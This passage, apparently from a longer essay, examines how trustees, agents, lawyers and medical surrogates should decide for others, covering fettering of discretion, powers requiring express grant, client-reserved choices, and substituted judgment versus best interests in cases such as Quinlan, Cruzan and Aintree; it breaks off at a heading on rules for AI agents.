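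Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, place more weight on how a fiduciary thinks. They argue that a fiduciary can do exactly what a loyal one would have done and still be disloyal. One of their examples is a Delaware case about Nine Systems, a start-up whose directors approved a refinancing in 2002 that cut some shareholders' stake from 26 percent to 2 percent. The directors valued the company at 4 million dollars with a rough, handwritten calculation, and held meetings on the Sabbath and other Jewish holidays, when they knew the only independent director could not attend. The court later found that the company had been worth almost nothing, so the price had been more than fair to the shareholders, but still held that the directors had breached their duties.

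On this account, a trustee must find out about both Ana and Beth, keep up with changes in their lives, and act for their sake, even if nothing he learns will rank their plans. His motives need particular attention because the reasons on each side are so evenly matched. A slight dislike of Beth could decide the matter, and the reasons he gives for choosing Ana would still be good ones. Galoob and Leib think that dislike alone is not disloyal, but that acting on it can be.

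Galoob and Leib also discuss an example from the Restatement of Agency, in which an agent with sole discretion flips a coin instead of looking for the relevant information. The agent breaches the duty of good faith, although he could properly have taken the same action after honestly trying to inform himself. Galoob and Leib treat the coin toss as a sign of indifference to the principal's interests.

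It is less clear what they should say about a trustee who studies both plans for a month, finds neither better and then tosses a coin. He isn't indifferent to the sisters, and the coin toss keeps any dislike of Beth out of the decision. The Restatement's example doesn't show that he is at fault, because his fault would have to be something other than ignorance. Chang would still object to the coin toss, but the law doesn't require the trustee to make the kind of commitment she has in mind.

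### Why trustees may not bind themselves in advance

Suppose the trustee tells Ana in January that she will have the money in June, but in May Beth wins a place at a conservatoire. The trustee must reconsider, because the law forbids him to fetter his discretion, which means committing in advance to how he will use it. Professional Planner's *The little-known rule with huge implications for self-managed super funds* (2014) quotes the Australian judge Paul Finn, who wrote that a fiduciary cannot do this by an earlier resolution or by a contract, even one with a beneficiary. Australian lawyers often cite the Federal Court of Australia's *Fitzwood Pty Ltd v Unique Goal Pty Ltd (in liquidation)* (2001) for the rule. Burgess (2024), in *Prohibition on fettering of trustee decision making not absolute*, quotes the court's statement that nobody can enforce such a resolution.

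The rule can defeat even a decision that the trustee called final. The law firm Ogier reports a case in which a beneficiary believed that the trustee's "final decision" had entitled him to half of a fund. The court held that the decision only recorded the trustee's thinking at the time and would not become final until the trustee acted on it, for example by paying out the money. Trustees may consider their earlier thinking but must decide based on the circumstances when they act.

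The rule limits one remedy for a delegate whose choices are each permissible but add up to a loss. A trustee can keep a record of what he has given up and consider what would be lost by changing course, but he cannot treat the record as settling the matter if a beneficiary's needs have changed. A person who commits to a career may refuse to reconsider when a rival offer arrives, because she would be giving up only her own opportunities. But the trustee holds his discretion for both Ana and Beth, and a promise to one could keep him from considering the other fairly.

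The rule has limits, as Burgess's title indicates. A trustee who has the power to sell a house can sign a contract in March to transfer it in June, because he uses the power when he signs and is not merely promising to use it in a certain way later. The rule can also be hard on people who rely on what trustees tell them. Boodle Hatfield's *Proprietary estoppel claim against trustees* describes a claim that depended on trustees' assurances. The trustees argued that any undertakings, policies or premature views they had expressed could not bind their later decisions. If Ana signs a lease because of what the trustee told her in January, she may have to pay the rent even though she cannot open her restaurant.

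### Powers that need an express grant

The father could give his trustee a very broad power with a few general words. Someone who signs a power of attorney, a document authorising another person to act for her, cannot always do so. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute from 2006 that many American states have adopted, lists acts that the agent may perform only if the document expressly grants the authority. Under section 201(a), they are to:

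- create, change, revoke or end a trust during the principal's lifetime
- make a gift
- create or change rights of survivorship, which pass jointly owned property to the surviving owner
- create or change a beneficiary designation, such as the name on a life insurance policy
- delegate the agent's authority to someone else
- waive the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, including a survivor's benefit under a retirement plan
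- exercise fiduciary powers that the principal is able to delegate
- disclaim property, in an optional clause that states may include

A document that lets the agent do everything the principal could do does not grant these powers, though it does grant authority to sell her house. So an agent might be able to sell a family home for half a million dollars but not give the principal's niece a necklace. The official commentary explains that the listed acts put the principal's property, and her plans for it after her death, at particular risk.

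Even an expressly granted power has limits. Unless the document says otherwise, general authority to make gifts lets the agent give each recipient no more than the annual federal gift tax exclusion. The agent must follow the principal's objectives if he knows them. If he doesn't, he must act in her best interest, considering factors such as her taxes, future needs and history of giving. Unless the document allows it, an agent who is not her spouse, ancestor or descendant cannot use the listed powers to benefit himself or anyone he has a legal duty to support.

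Under section 114, everything the agent does must be in line with the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise in her best interest. He must also act in good faith and within his authority, and the document cannot waive any of these duties. The agent can often use these rules to work out how to fill a gap in her instructions, but they give him no further guidance if he doesn't know what she expects and two options are on a par for her.

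Another duty in section 114, which the document can change, sometimes gives the agent a reason to choose between otherwise equal options. He must try to preserve the principal's estate plan, as far as he knows it and if doing so is consistent with her best interest. Suppose he has to sell either a cottage or some shares to pay for her nursing care, and neither sale would be better for her. If her will leaves the cottage to her son and makes no special provision for the shares, he has a reason to sell the shares. He can rely on the choice recorded in her will instead of guessing which she would prefer to keep.

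### Decisions that belong to the client

Lawyers have authority to make many decisions that their clients never discuss with them. Rule 1.2(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own rules, requires a lawyer to follow the client's decisions about the objectives of a case and to consult the client about how to pursue them. Under the rule, the client decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

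The boundary between objectives and means is not always clear, and clients can care a lot about means. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), a jury had convicted David Barnes of robbery and assault, and he wanted his appointed lawyer to raise several arguments on appeal. The lawyer left out some that were not frivolous, and the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require him to include them. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that a good advocate drops weak arguments so that judges will notice the strong ones. But he also wrote that the accused has the authority to decide whether to plead guilty, waive a jury, testify or appeal. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that a lawyer should help a client pursue the case the client wants to make, even if the lawyer has better judgment.

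Two later death penalty cases concerned lawyers who told the jury that their clients were guilty, hoping to save the clients' lives. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), Joe Elton Nixon had confessed to murder, and his lawyer thought that denying it would destroy the lawyer's own credibility when he later argued against a death sentence. He explained the plan to Nixon at least three times, and Nixon neither agreed nor objected. The jury sentenced Nixon to death. The Supreme Court held that the lawyer had not needed Nixon's explicit consent, because a client who will not respond cannot prevent his lawyer from choosing a reasonable strategy.

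In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), Robert McCoy was accused of killing three members of his estranged wife's family. He insisted he had been out of state and told his lawyer not to admit the killings. The lawyer admitted them anyway, and the jury sentenced McCoy to death. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Ginsburg wrote that a client may care more about not admitting he killed his relatives than about improving his chances of avoiding execution, so maintaining his innocence was an objective for him to choose. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that the lawyer had not conceded first-degree murder because he admitted only the killings and disputed McCoy's intent.

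In these cases, the effect of a client's silence or objection depends on the decision. Barnes's lawyer could leave out an argument even though Barnes wanted it. Nixon's lawyer could admit guilt because Nixon had said nothing, but McCoy's objection ruled out the same strategy. A defendant must agree to a guilty plea himself, and the court noted in *Nixon* that silence is not enough. Besides whether a decision is important, a lawyer therefore needs to know whether he can make it despite the client's objection, only if the client doesn't object, or not at all.

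McCoy won a new trial because his lawyer had made a decision that was his client's to make. McCoy did not have to show that a jury might have acquitted him if the lawyer had denied the killings. Ashley Dawson-Damer, by contrast, lost because her trustee had the power to decide and would have made the same decision if it had done its job properly.

### Decisions that nobody may make for someone else

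A client who objects can make the decision herself. An adult with severe dementia may be unable to, and in England and Wales the Mental Capacity Act 2005 generally lets others decide for her in her best interests. Sections 27 to 29 list exceptions. Under section 27, the Act does not let anyone consent on her behalf to:

- marriage or a civil partnership
- sexual relations
- a divorce or the dissolution of a civil partnership on the ground of two years' separation (Parliament has since replaced this ground)
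- the placement of a child for adoption, or an adoption order
- fertility treatment and related matters that need consent under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act

It also does not let anyone carry out her parental responsibilities for her, except those concerning a child's property. Section 29 applies the same rule to voting in elections for public office and in referendums.

Section 28 prevents anyone from using the Act to give or consent to treatment for mental disorder when the Mental Health Act regulates that treatment. This leaves the matter to the other statute but doesn't reserve the decision for the patient, since doctors can sometimes give such treatment without her consent.

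If a person cannot make one of the decisions in section 27 herself, usually nobody makes it. For example, she stays unmarried even if marriage might have made her happy. Adoption is different because the child cannot wait indefinitely. Under the adoption legislation, a court may dispense with the consent of a parent who lacks capacity, but it does not consent in her place.

Under these rules, a person must make the choice herself, but someone else may carry it out. A British voter who cannot get to a polling station may appoint a proxy to cast her vote, and Montana allows some couples to marry with stand-ins for both of them. The stand-ins may say the words at the ceremony, but they cannot decide whether the couple marries.

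### What reserved choices have in common

The difficulty of a choice does not explain whether the law reserves it. The trustee may settle a very hard choice between Ana and Beth, but nobody may agree to a marriage on behalf of a woman with dementia, even if everyone who knows her thinks it would plainly be good for her.

Permanence makes a mistake worse, but it cannot be what decides which choices the law reserves. Some reserved choices are hard to undo. A principal may never recover a gift, and a parent cannot easily reverse an adoption. But selling a family home is usually permanent too, and an ordinary power of attorney lets an agent do it. Medical surrogates can even agree to end life support. Changing the name on an insurance policy needs an express grant, even though the change is normally easy to undo while the principal is alive and competent.

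Many reserved choices instead affect who a person is or whom she is close to, such as marriage, sex and McCoy's refusal to admit to killing his family. This explanation fits wills poorly, because few documents reveal more about a person's relationships, yet the Court of Protection, which decides for adults in England and Wales who lack capacity, can make a will for one of them. It also does not explain why American law requires an express grant before an agent may delegate his authority to someone else, since delegation need not affect the principal's identity.

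The risk of self-dealing explains much of section 201(a). An agent who can change a life insurance policy could name himself as beneficiary, and he might do so after the principal has lost the ability to notice. But the section also covers gifts to a charity the agent has no connection to. And the rule against agents benefiting themselves exempts spouses and descendants, who often have the most to gain. The drafters presumably expected many principals to want to benefit their families. Self-dealing explains even less about marriage, since a daughter who consented to marriage on her mother's behalf might lose an inheritance as a result.

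Another explanation is that some choices are valuable only if the person makes them herself. An operation can help a patient who can't consent to it, so it makes sense to let someone else consent. But much or all of the value of sex and marriage depends on the person wanting them. This explanation is close to Chang's view that nobody can make a commitment for someone else, although it doesn't depend on Chang's theory of reasons. But a gift of money is just as useful to a niece if an agent made it, and the law treats it as the principal's gift if the agent had the authority.

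Voting in public elections does not fit this explanation easily either. Voting does not always require a personal choice, since a shareholder can let a proxy decide how to vote her shares and the votes still count as hers. Public elections are different partly because each citizen has an equal vote. A son who chose how to vote for his mother would in effect have two votes, even if he voted exactly as she would have. The law reserves the choice for the mother to protect other voters as well as her.

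## Court decisions and standards for medical surrogates

Under English law, nobody can agree to a marriage on behalf of a woman with dementia, but her doctors may switch off her ventilator if keeping it on is not in her best interests. In most American states, her husband or daughter could agree to switching it off. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) cites a study in which 47 percent of hospital patients over 65 needed someone else to decide for them within two days of admission. Few patients leave instructions, so courts and philosophers have had to work out how surrogates should decide without them.

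### The usual order of standards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the orthodox legal view as an order of priority:

1. If the patient left instructions, such as a living will refusing a ventilator, follow them.
2. If she left none, use substituted judgment: decide as she would have decided, going by her past decisions and values.
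3. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, or she was never able to make such decisions, choose what is best for her.

The first two steps rest on respect for autonomy and the third on beneficence, the duty to benefit people. Doctors must accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment even if they think it foolish, and on the orthodox view she should not lose that protection by falling unconscious. Toomey (2024), in *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision-Making*, asks why the law requires surrogates to use substituted judgment, since the decision the patient would have made may be very bad.

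Writers also disagree about the first two steps. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström 2007) reports that some regard written instructions as binding. Others regard them only as the best evidence of what the patient would decide now. Suppose a woman refused ventilation in writing ten years ago, when her disease was always fatal, but doctors can now cure it with a week on a ventilator. Her surrogate must refuse ventilation on the first view but may consent to it on the second.

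Dementia complicates both views. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who identified with her intellect and wrote that she did not want doctors to prolong her life if she developed Alzheimer's disease. She now has it, no longer cares about her intellect, and enjoys gardening and music. Ronald Dworkin would follow her earlier wishes because she has lost the capacity for autonomy. Agnieszka Jaworska would follow her present values as long as she can still value anything, even if she needs a surrogate's help to act on them.

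Substituted judgment began as a rule about money. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815) and later cases, English courts controlled the property of people then called lunatics and could spend it only for their benefit. Phillips and Wendler explain that judges began asking what the owner would have wanted so that they could give some of it to needy relatives. Broström adds that courts later reasoned the same way about people who had never been competent. The only possible evidence of what such a person would have decided was what a reasonable person would do.

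### From Quinlan to Cruzan

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *In Re Quinlan* (1976) applied the idea to life support. Karen Ann Quinlan, 22, was permanently unconscious and on a respirator, and her father, Joseph, wanted authority to have it turned off. The court let her guardian and family use their best judgment about whether she would have refused the respirator. Her doctors first had to conclude that she had no reasonable chance of regaining consciousness, and a hospital ethics committee had to agree.

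The court asked for very little evidence about Karen herself. She had told friends she would not want machines to keep her alive, but the judges gave these remarks no weight because they were remote and impersonal. *Quinlan, in Re*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, quotes the court's belief that the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice for themselves or those closest to them. Five years later, in *In Re Grady*, Justice Pashman called the problem in *Quinlan* a paradox, because preserving the freedom of someone who can't exercise it meant letting others make a profoundly personal decision for her.

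In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the highest court in Massachusetts applied substituted judgment to a man who had never been able to make his own medical decisions. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a mental age of under three, and had leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50 percent chance of a remission that would probably last between two and thirteen months. He would have suffered its side effects without understanding why, and staff might have had to restrain him. The court approved withholding chemotherapy. It accepted that most people would choose the treatment, but asked what Saikewicz would choose if he were competent and took his present and future incompetence into account. It also wanted a judge to make such decisions, whereas the New Jersey court had relied on the family, doctors and an ethics committee.

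Saikewicz had no earlier wishes for the court to reconstruct, so on the orthodox view the best interests standard applied. The court's reasons (pain, fear and a short remission) read much more like an assessment of his interests than a finding about his will. Still, the court was right not to follow the choice most patients make, because those patients could understand why the treatment was hurting them and he could not.

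New Jersey's courts next considered the case of Claire Conroy, an 84-year-old nursing-home resident who was conscious but barely able to respond. Her nephew wanted her feeding tube removed. Her doctors agreed that her mental condition would not improve, but one observed that none of her illnesses was fatal. She died with the tube in place before the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1983) heard the case. In 1985, the state's Supreme Court used her case to set three tests for nursing-home residents with severe, permanent impairments who would probably die within about a year. A surrogate could stop treatment by meeting any one of them.

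| Test | Evidence of the patient's wishes | What else the surrogate must show |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Clear evidence that she would have refused the treatment | Nothing about benefits and burdens |
| Limited-objective | Some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused | The burdens of her life with treatment, chiefly unavoidable pain, markedly outweigh its benefits |
| Pure-objective | None | The burdens clearly and markedly outweigh the benefits, and her pain is so severe that treating her would be inhumane |

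The court found too little evidence to meet any of the tests in Conroy's case, although she had avoided doctors for most of her life. It also said it had erred in disregarding what Karen Quinlan had told her friends. The tests let a surrogate make up for weak evidence of the patient's wishes with strong evidence of her suffering. He may not stop treatment just because the considerations for and against it are evenly balanced.

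In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution allows a state to require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before a feeding tube is removed, and does not oblige the state to accept the family's judgment instead. A car crash in 1983 had left Nancy Cruzan permanently unconscious, and her parents asked for her feeding tube to be removed. She had once told a housemate that she would not want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court refused the request because it found that the evidence of her wishes did not meet the clear and convincing standard. After the US Supreme Court's decision, former colleagues recalled further conversations with her. A Missouri judge then found the evidence sufficient, and she died in December 1990 after the tube was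 removed.

### Conscious patients and the burden of proof

California normally left such decisions about permanently unconscious patients to a conservator, a court-appointed guardian who had to act in good faith and on medical advice. In *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001), the California Supreme Court required much more because the patient was conscious. Robert Wendland had crashed his truck in 1993 and spent more than a year in a coma. He woke unable to speak, walk or feed himself, but he could catch a ball and steer an electric wheelchair with help. He could also answer a doctor's questions by pressing a button for yes or no. When the doctor asked whether he wanted to die, he did not answer.

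Wendland's wife and conservator, Rose, decided not to have his feeding tube replaced after it came out, and his mother went to court to stop her. Rose and his brother recalled him saying before the accident that he would not want to live like a vegetable. The court held that these remarks did not show clearly enough that he would want to die in the condition he was in. A conservator who wants to end the life support of a conscious patient must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, either that the patient would have wanted this or that it is in the patient's best interests. The rule does not cover patients who left formal instructions or appointed their own surrogate. Wendland died of pneumonia a few weeks before the ruling.

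In most civil cases a claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter requirement, which makes sense if wrongly stopping treatment is worse than wrongly continuing it. Let *p* be the probability that the patient would refuse the treatment. Continuing goes against her wishes with probability *p*, and stopping goes against them with probability 1 − *p*. If wrongly stopping is *k* times as bad as wrongly continuing, a surrogate should stop only if *p* is greater than *k*(1 − *p*), or equivalently *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, 75 percent if wrongly stopping is three times as bad, and 90 percent if it is nine times as bad.

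Courts don't put a number on clear and convincing evidence, but the majority in *Cruzan* justified a high threshold on the grounds that a state can correct a wrong decision to continue treatment if new evidence appears, but can't correct a wrong decision to stop. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that either mistake is irrevocable for the patient, because a person kept alive against her will can't later have the death she wanted. His argument is strong for a patient who really would have refused treatment, but the majority's is more convincing for Wendland, who could still experience the effects of his wife's decision.

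The calculation assumes that the patient would have chosen one way or the other. If she never formed a view and her values favour neither course, there is no wish for *p* to measure. Her surrogate will not reach the threshold, even after questioning many friends and relatives. Treatment then continues unless the surrogate can show that it is against the patient's interests, so a rule about proof settles a choice that the patient left open.

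### Best interests in England

In England, the House of Lords declined to adopt substituted judgment in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), and the Mental Capacity Act makes the patient's best interests the test instead. A patient's valid advance refusal of treatment still binds her doctors. Relatives have no general power to decide for her unless she gave it to them in advance or a court appointed them, so doctors often make the decision after consulting the family.

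Section 4 of the Act requires the person deciding to consider whether the patient is likely to regain capacity, her past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, and anything else she would probably have considered. The person deciding must also involve her as far as possible and, where practicable, consult her carers and others with an interest in her welfare. If the decision is about life-sustaining treatment, the person deciding must not be motivated by a wish to bring about her death. The Act doesn't rank these considerations. A surrogate following the American order would normally stop on learning what the patient would have decided, but under section 4 that is only one of the things to weigh.

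The UK Supreme Court explained how to do the weighing in *Aintree University Hospitals v James* (2013). David James, a musician in his sixties, had spent months in intensive care. His hospital asked for a declaration that, if he got worse, it could lawfully withhold resuscitation, dialysis and drugs to support his circulation. His family objected. The first judge refused the declaration, partly because James still took pleasure in his family's visits. The Court of Appeal granted it after his condition deteriorated, and he died ten days later. Lady Hale held for the Supreme Court that the first judge had applied the law correctly, but that the Court of Appeal had reached the right result on the facts as they then stood.

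She said the court should consider the matter from this patient's point of view rather than ask what a reasonable patient would want. His wishes would not necessarily prevail, because even a patient with capacity can't demand whatever treatment he likes. This approach brings English law close to substituted judgment whenever there is good evidence of what mattered to the patient. The two differ most when his wishes are clear but following them would do him serious harm.

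The unranked list leaves judges a lot of freedom. *Is Mental Capacity Law Law?* discusses Joseph Raz's thought experiment about courts whose only instruction is to make whatever decision seems best to them in the circumstances. English judges have less freedom than that, because section 4 lists what they must consider. But it assigns no weights to those considerations, so if they are finely balanced, two judges could apply it correctly to the same patient and reach different decisions.

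### Which patient would have decided

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the question "what would she have decided?" has no definite content. Competence comes in degrees, and the usual wording does not specify how competent the imagined patient should be. It also does not specify her mood, her beliefs, how much she knows about her illness, or the circumstances in which she decides.

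The objection from Broström and his colleagues differs from an older puzzle about the same words. If a stroke patient were competent, she might not have had the stroke, and so would not need any treatment. The philosopher Deborah Barnbaum answers this puzzle by imagining a competent patient who decides what should happen to her in the actual world, where she is incapacitated. The Massachusetts court asked something similar about Saikewicz. But this approach does not answer their objection, because it leaves open which competent patient to imagine.

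Stout's *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* describes the case of Phil, a retired philosopher who devoted his life to rational inquiry and his family. Late in life he developed anxiety and panic attacks, and even minor decisions frightened him. A stroke then left him permanently unconscious on a respirator, and his eldest daughter had to decide whether to turn it off.

She could imagine Phil at his most capable. He would see that he can never think or enjoy his family's company again, and that his treatment may be a burden to them, so he would probably refuse the respirator. Or she could imagine him as he was in the last week before the stroke, when he would probably find the decision too frightening and leave the respirator on. She could fairly choose either version. The younger Phil reasoned better, but the older Phil was the most recent one, and if he was still competent,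 his doctors would have had to respect his decision despite his anxiety.

Other ways of filling in the question also have problems. The daughter might ask what Phil would characteristically have decided, but Broström and his colleagues point out that a person's characteristic state may be a poor one for making decisions. Someone who was mildly depressed for most of his life, for example, might characteristically have been unable to make up his mind. If she instead asks what Phil would have decided if he were calm, fully informed and thinking clearly, she is imagining someone who never existed, and it is hard to see how following that person's decision would respect the real Phil's autonomy.

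More evidence would not settle the matter, because even if the daughter knew exactly what her father would have decided in any week of his life, she would still have to choose which week's decision to follow. In this respect she resembles the delegate whose principal finds Lisbon and Barcelona on a par. But the objection does not affect every patient. If Phil had refused respirators consistently for forty years, in good moods and bad, all the fair versions of him would agree, and his daughter would not need to choose among them.

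In *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, Broström and Johansson (2007) also question why such an answer should matter. There are good reasons to let people make their own choices. Choosing often feels good, and children learn to run their own lives by practising. But an unconscious patient feels nothing when her surrogate guesses correctly, and a patient who will never recover has nothing to practise for. They conclude that anyone who bases substituted judgment on self-determination must argue that its value extends to choices the patient never made.

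### Following the patient's values

Phillips and Wendler accept that surrogates can't respect an unconscious patient's liberty, because she is making no choices they could interfere with. They think surrogates can still respect her autonomy in another sense, by making sure her life continues to follow her own values. A surrogate should therefore choose whatever best promotes the life the patient endorsed. What she would have decided is often good evidence of which choice that is, but it is not itself the standard.

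They test the idea on a patient who always refused injections and now, unconscious, needs antibiotics through a drip. If she refused because her religion forbids invasive procedures, her surrogate has a strong reason to refuse too. If she refused out of a fear she regretted and thought baseless, her surrogate can accept the drip, since refusing would only repeat a failure she wished she could overcome. Under a literal reading of substituted judgment, the surrogate would refuse in both cases.

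The endorsed life approach works fairly well in Phil's case. His daughter can ask whether he endorsed his late caution or suffered from it, instead of choosing between two imagined patients. Phillips and Wendler would also have her disregard any past values that he abandoned while competent. But he may never have told anyone how he felt about his caution, and he might have regretted it on some days and been grateful for it on others.

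The philosopher Daniel Brudney proposed a related standard based on authenticity, under which a surrogate tries to continue the life the patient led. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* explains that the surrogate asks what the patient would want done, which can differ from what the patient would choose at a particular moment. Phillips and Wendler object with the case of a man who loved his family but, under the stress of medical decisions, often got angry and ignored their interests, and always apologised afterwards. They see little value in a surrogate repeating this pattern for him.

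The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the way a person lived may be the most genuine sign of what he valued. In *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making*, Phillips and Wendler agree that it is usually the best evidence, but say it should give way when the patient told people otherwise. In *Some comments on the substituted judgement standard*, Egonsson (2010) asks surrogates to infer what the patient actually thought about such decisions. Surrogates then don't have to imagine a hypothetical patient, but the standard gives no answer when the patient never thought about such decisions.

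Stout objects that the endorsed life approach gives no help when the patient's endorsed values conflict. His mixed judgment standard has the surrogate ask, "what would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" Phil's daughter starts from his love of inquiry and of his family, reasons in her own way, and decides to turn off the respirator. Because she uses her own judgment, she doesn't need to reconstruct how her father would have decided, whether or not he would have been frightened.

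That works for Phil because his two values support the same decision. Suppose instead that he has a good chance of waking with his mind intact after two years of treatment, but the treatment will exhaust his wife and use up her savings. His two daughters both adopt his values but weigh them differently, so one decides that he should have the treatment and the other decides that he should not. Both have followed Stout's standard correctly. The outcome therefore depends on which daughter the hospital telephoned, and on how she weighs his values rather than how he would.

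Stout concedes that the result is not strictly the patient's own autonomous decision and calls it "jointly autonomous". He thinks no one can get closer, because people who knew the patient can see his values but not his way of deciding. The concession is sensible, but it weakens his complaint against Phillips and Wendler, who acknowledge that several options may fit the patient's life equally well, leaving no uniquely correct choice. In such cases, Stout's standard lets the surrogate settle what the patient's values left open.

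Stout's standard also depends on deciding which values were Phil's. Stout agrees that Phil's daughter should honour his later wish for security if it was a new value rather than a symptom. She may therefore still have to choose between two accounts of what her father cared about, even though she has avoided choosing between two imagined decision-makers.

### Reporting a wish and making a decision

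Some surrogates don't feel that they are deciding anything. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (Braun, Naik and McCullough, 2009) draws on interviews with African-American, white and Hispanic people who had been surrogates for seriously ill patients. Those who were very sure what the patient wanted saw themselves as reporting the patient's wishes or making sure that doctors followed them. The less sure they were, the more burdened they felt.

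The article gives two examples. Mr H had a progressive nerve disease and said repeatedly over several years that he never wanted to be on a ventilator. He confirmed this when he began struggling to breathe. Once he became delirious, the doctor turned to his wife, who repeated what he had told her. Mrs F had lung disease and advanced cancer and had never discussed medical care with her husband. After ten days on a ventilator, she had suffered a heart attack, a small stroke and kidney failure. Her husband had to choose between a tracheostomy, which would allow longer ventilation through an opening in her neck, and comfort care without the ventilator. He asked the doctors to do everything while he came to terms with losing her.

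Braun and colleagues say that only Mrs F's husband had a real decision to make. They advise doctors to treat a request to "do everything" as a sign that the surrogate may need help with the burden, rather than as an irrational choice to argue with. When the surrogate can report what the patient wanted, the doctor should point out that the patient has already decided and recommend the treatment that follows from that decision. This advice is humane, and it lets Mr H's wife avoid blaming herself for a death that he chose to risk.

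The distinction between reports and genuine decisions works less well as a replacement for the standards. Braun and colleagues link reports to substituted judgment and genuine decisions to best interests, but Phil's daughter does not clearly fit either category. He never told her his wishes about respirators, so she has nothing to report, yet she would be reasoning from his values and not from what is good for people in general. Surrogates also often misjudge what patients want, and may feel certain of a preference the patient never had. A surrogate's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she is reporting a wish or making a decision.

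A surrogate can also be certain that the patient was undecided. If Mrs F had told her husband that she had thought about ventilators for years and could not make up her mind, he could report this with complete confidence but would still have to make the decision.

### Brudney's critique and the replies

In a 2025 article on what he calls the paradigm case mistake, Brudney argued that even a correct answer about what the patient would choose may carry little moral weight. According to *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, an editorial published with the article (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025), he holds that the weight depends on four "axes of authenticity": how stable the patient's values were over time, how well they fitted together at any one time, how far she affirmed them on reflection, and how committed she was to them.

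Brudney compares two unconscious Jehovah's Witnesses who would certainly refuse a blood transfusion if they could speak. One has been devout for many years. The other converted recently, is not particularly devout, and has belonged to several other faiths. Substituted judgment gives the same answer for both, and surrogates usually give it the same weight. Brudney thinks that answer should be close to decisive for the first patient but may count for relatively little for the second. He thinks people mistakenly treat the first patient as the model for everyone.

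Under Brudney's argument, the recent convert's interest in staying alive could outweigh his probable refusal. Doctors must respect a competent adult's refusal without testing his devotion, and the convert would lose this protection when he passed out. Brudney can answer that an unconscious man is no longer exercising any agency for doctors to respect. But using the four scores requires far more knowledge of a patient than predicting what he would say, and a doctor who disapproves of the refusal could easily judge his faith shallow.

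Moore and colleagues found the replies ambivalent. Some commentators insisted all the more on finding out what the patient would have wanted and following it. Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder criticised the false accuracy and certainty with which people do this, and blamed the pressures of clinical practice for distorting the purpose of substituted judgment. Others observed that surrogates and doctors struggle to turn a patient's values into a course of action even when they know those values. The editors thought only John Lantos fully faced Brudney's point that some uncertainty at the bedside will remain however well people communicate their values.

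The editors wonder whether agonising over the question together might be worthwhile even if nobody believes it has an accurate answer. Broström had already suggested that it might be, because asking what the patient would have wanted expresses respect. The surrogate acknowledges a point of view other than her own and tries to interpret it charitably. This rules out disrespectful ways of imagining the patient, such as picturing Phil in the middle of a panic attack, but doesn't require one exact version of him. On this view, a surrogate who tries honestly and gets the answer wrong has not failed the patient. That is consoling for families, but a patient who badly wanted the ventilator off might reasonably have hoped that the surrogate would also make the right decision.

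### When neither values nor interests favour a treatment

Suppose a mother with dementia has a skin cancer on her face. Surgeons can remove it in one operation that will leave a large scar. Radiotherapy would leave a smaller mark but take a month of hospital visits. Her doctors expect both to work equally well. She always cared about her appearance and hated hospitals, and nothing she ever did shows which mattered more to her. Neither treatment is better for her overall, and her daughter has to choose.

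The standards permit either treatment. Both fit the life the mother endorsed, so on Phillips and Wendler's account the daughter has no single correct answer to find. They compare such cases to choosing among favourite restaurants, and say that once a patient can no longer choose, guessing which pair of socks she would arbitrarily have put on has no value for her. The best interests standard does not favour either treatment, since neither serves the mother's interests better. Under section 4, someone who had considered everything on the list could reasonably choose either.

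The daughter may then choose because she has authority as surrogate and her mother needs treatment. Leaving the cancer untreated would be worse than either option, so somebody has to pick one, and the law or her mother has given her that task. She can't justify the choice as her mother's own. She is like the trustee deciding between Ana and Beth, except that their father deliberately left him the choice, while many patients never thought about who would decide for them. That is a reason to keep her authority narrow. She may choose only among the treatments that remain after she has honestly considered her mother's values and interests.

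Within those limits, the daughter may decide for reasons of her own. Broström rejects tossing a coin as a general standard for end-of-life decisions, but his objection is much weaker here, because she has already ruled out every worse option. She might also choose the operation because she is exhausted and could not manage a month of driving. Phillips and Wendler count a family's interests to the extent that the patient cared about them. If the comparison already includes the mother's wish to spare her daughter, the daughter can't count that wish again. But she can still choose based on her own tiredness, because doing so leaves her mother no worse off overall.

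Even a weak sign of preference should come before such reasons. If the mother pulls away whenever anyone mentions the hospital, this may not amount to a decision, but the daughter can learn something from it about how a month of visits would go. The same applies to Brudney's recent convert, whose preference is too shallow to outweigh serious harm but can still decide between otherwise evenly matched options. If the mother is only delirious from an infection and the cancer treatment can be delayed, the daughter should wait until the delirium clears and ask her.

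Life support is different because courts do not treat continuing and stopping it as equally available choices. In *James*, Lady Hale began from a strong presumption that it is in a person's best interests to stay alive. A conservator in Rose Wendland's position who found the reasons evenly balanced could not choose to stop life support, because she would lack the clear and convincing evidence she needed. Surrogates have had the most freedom when patients, like Karen Quinlan, are permanently unconscious, although *Cruzan* allows each state to take that freedom away.

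## Legal proposals and developers' rules for AI agents

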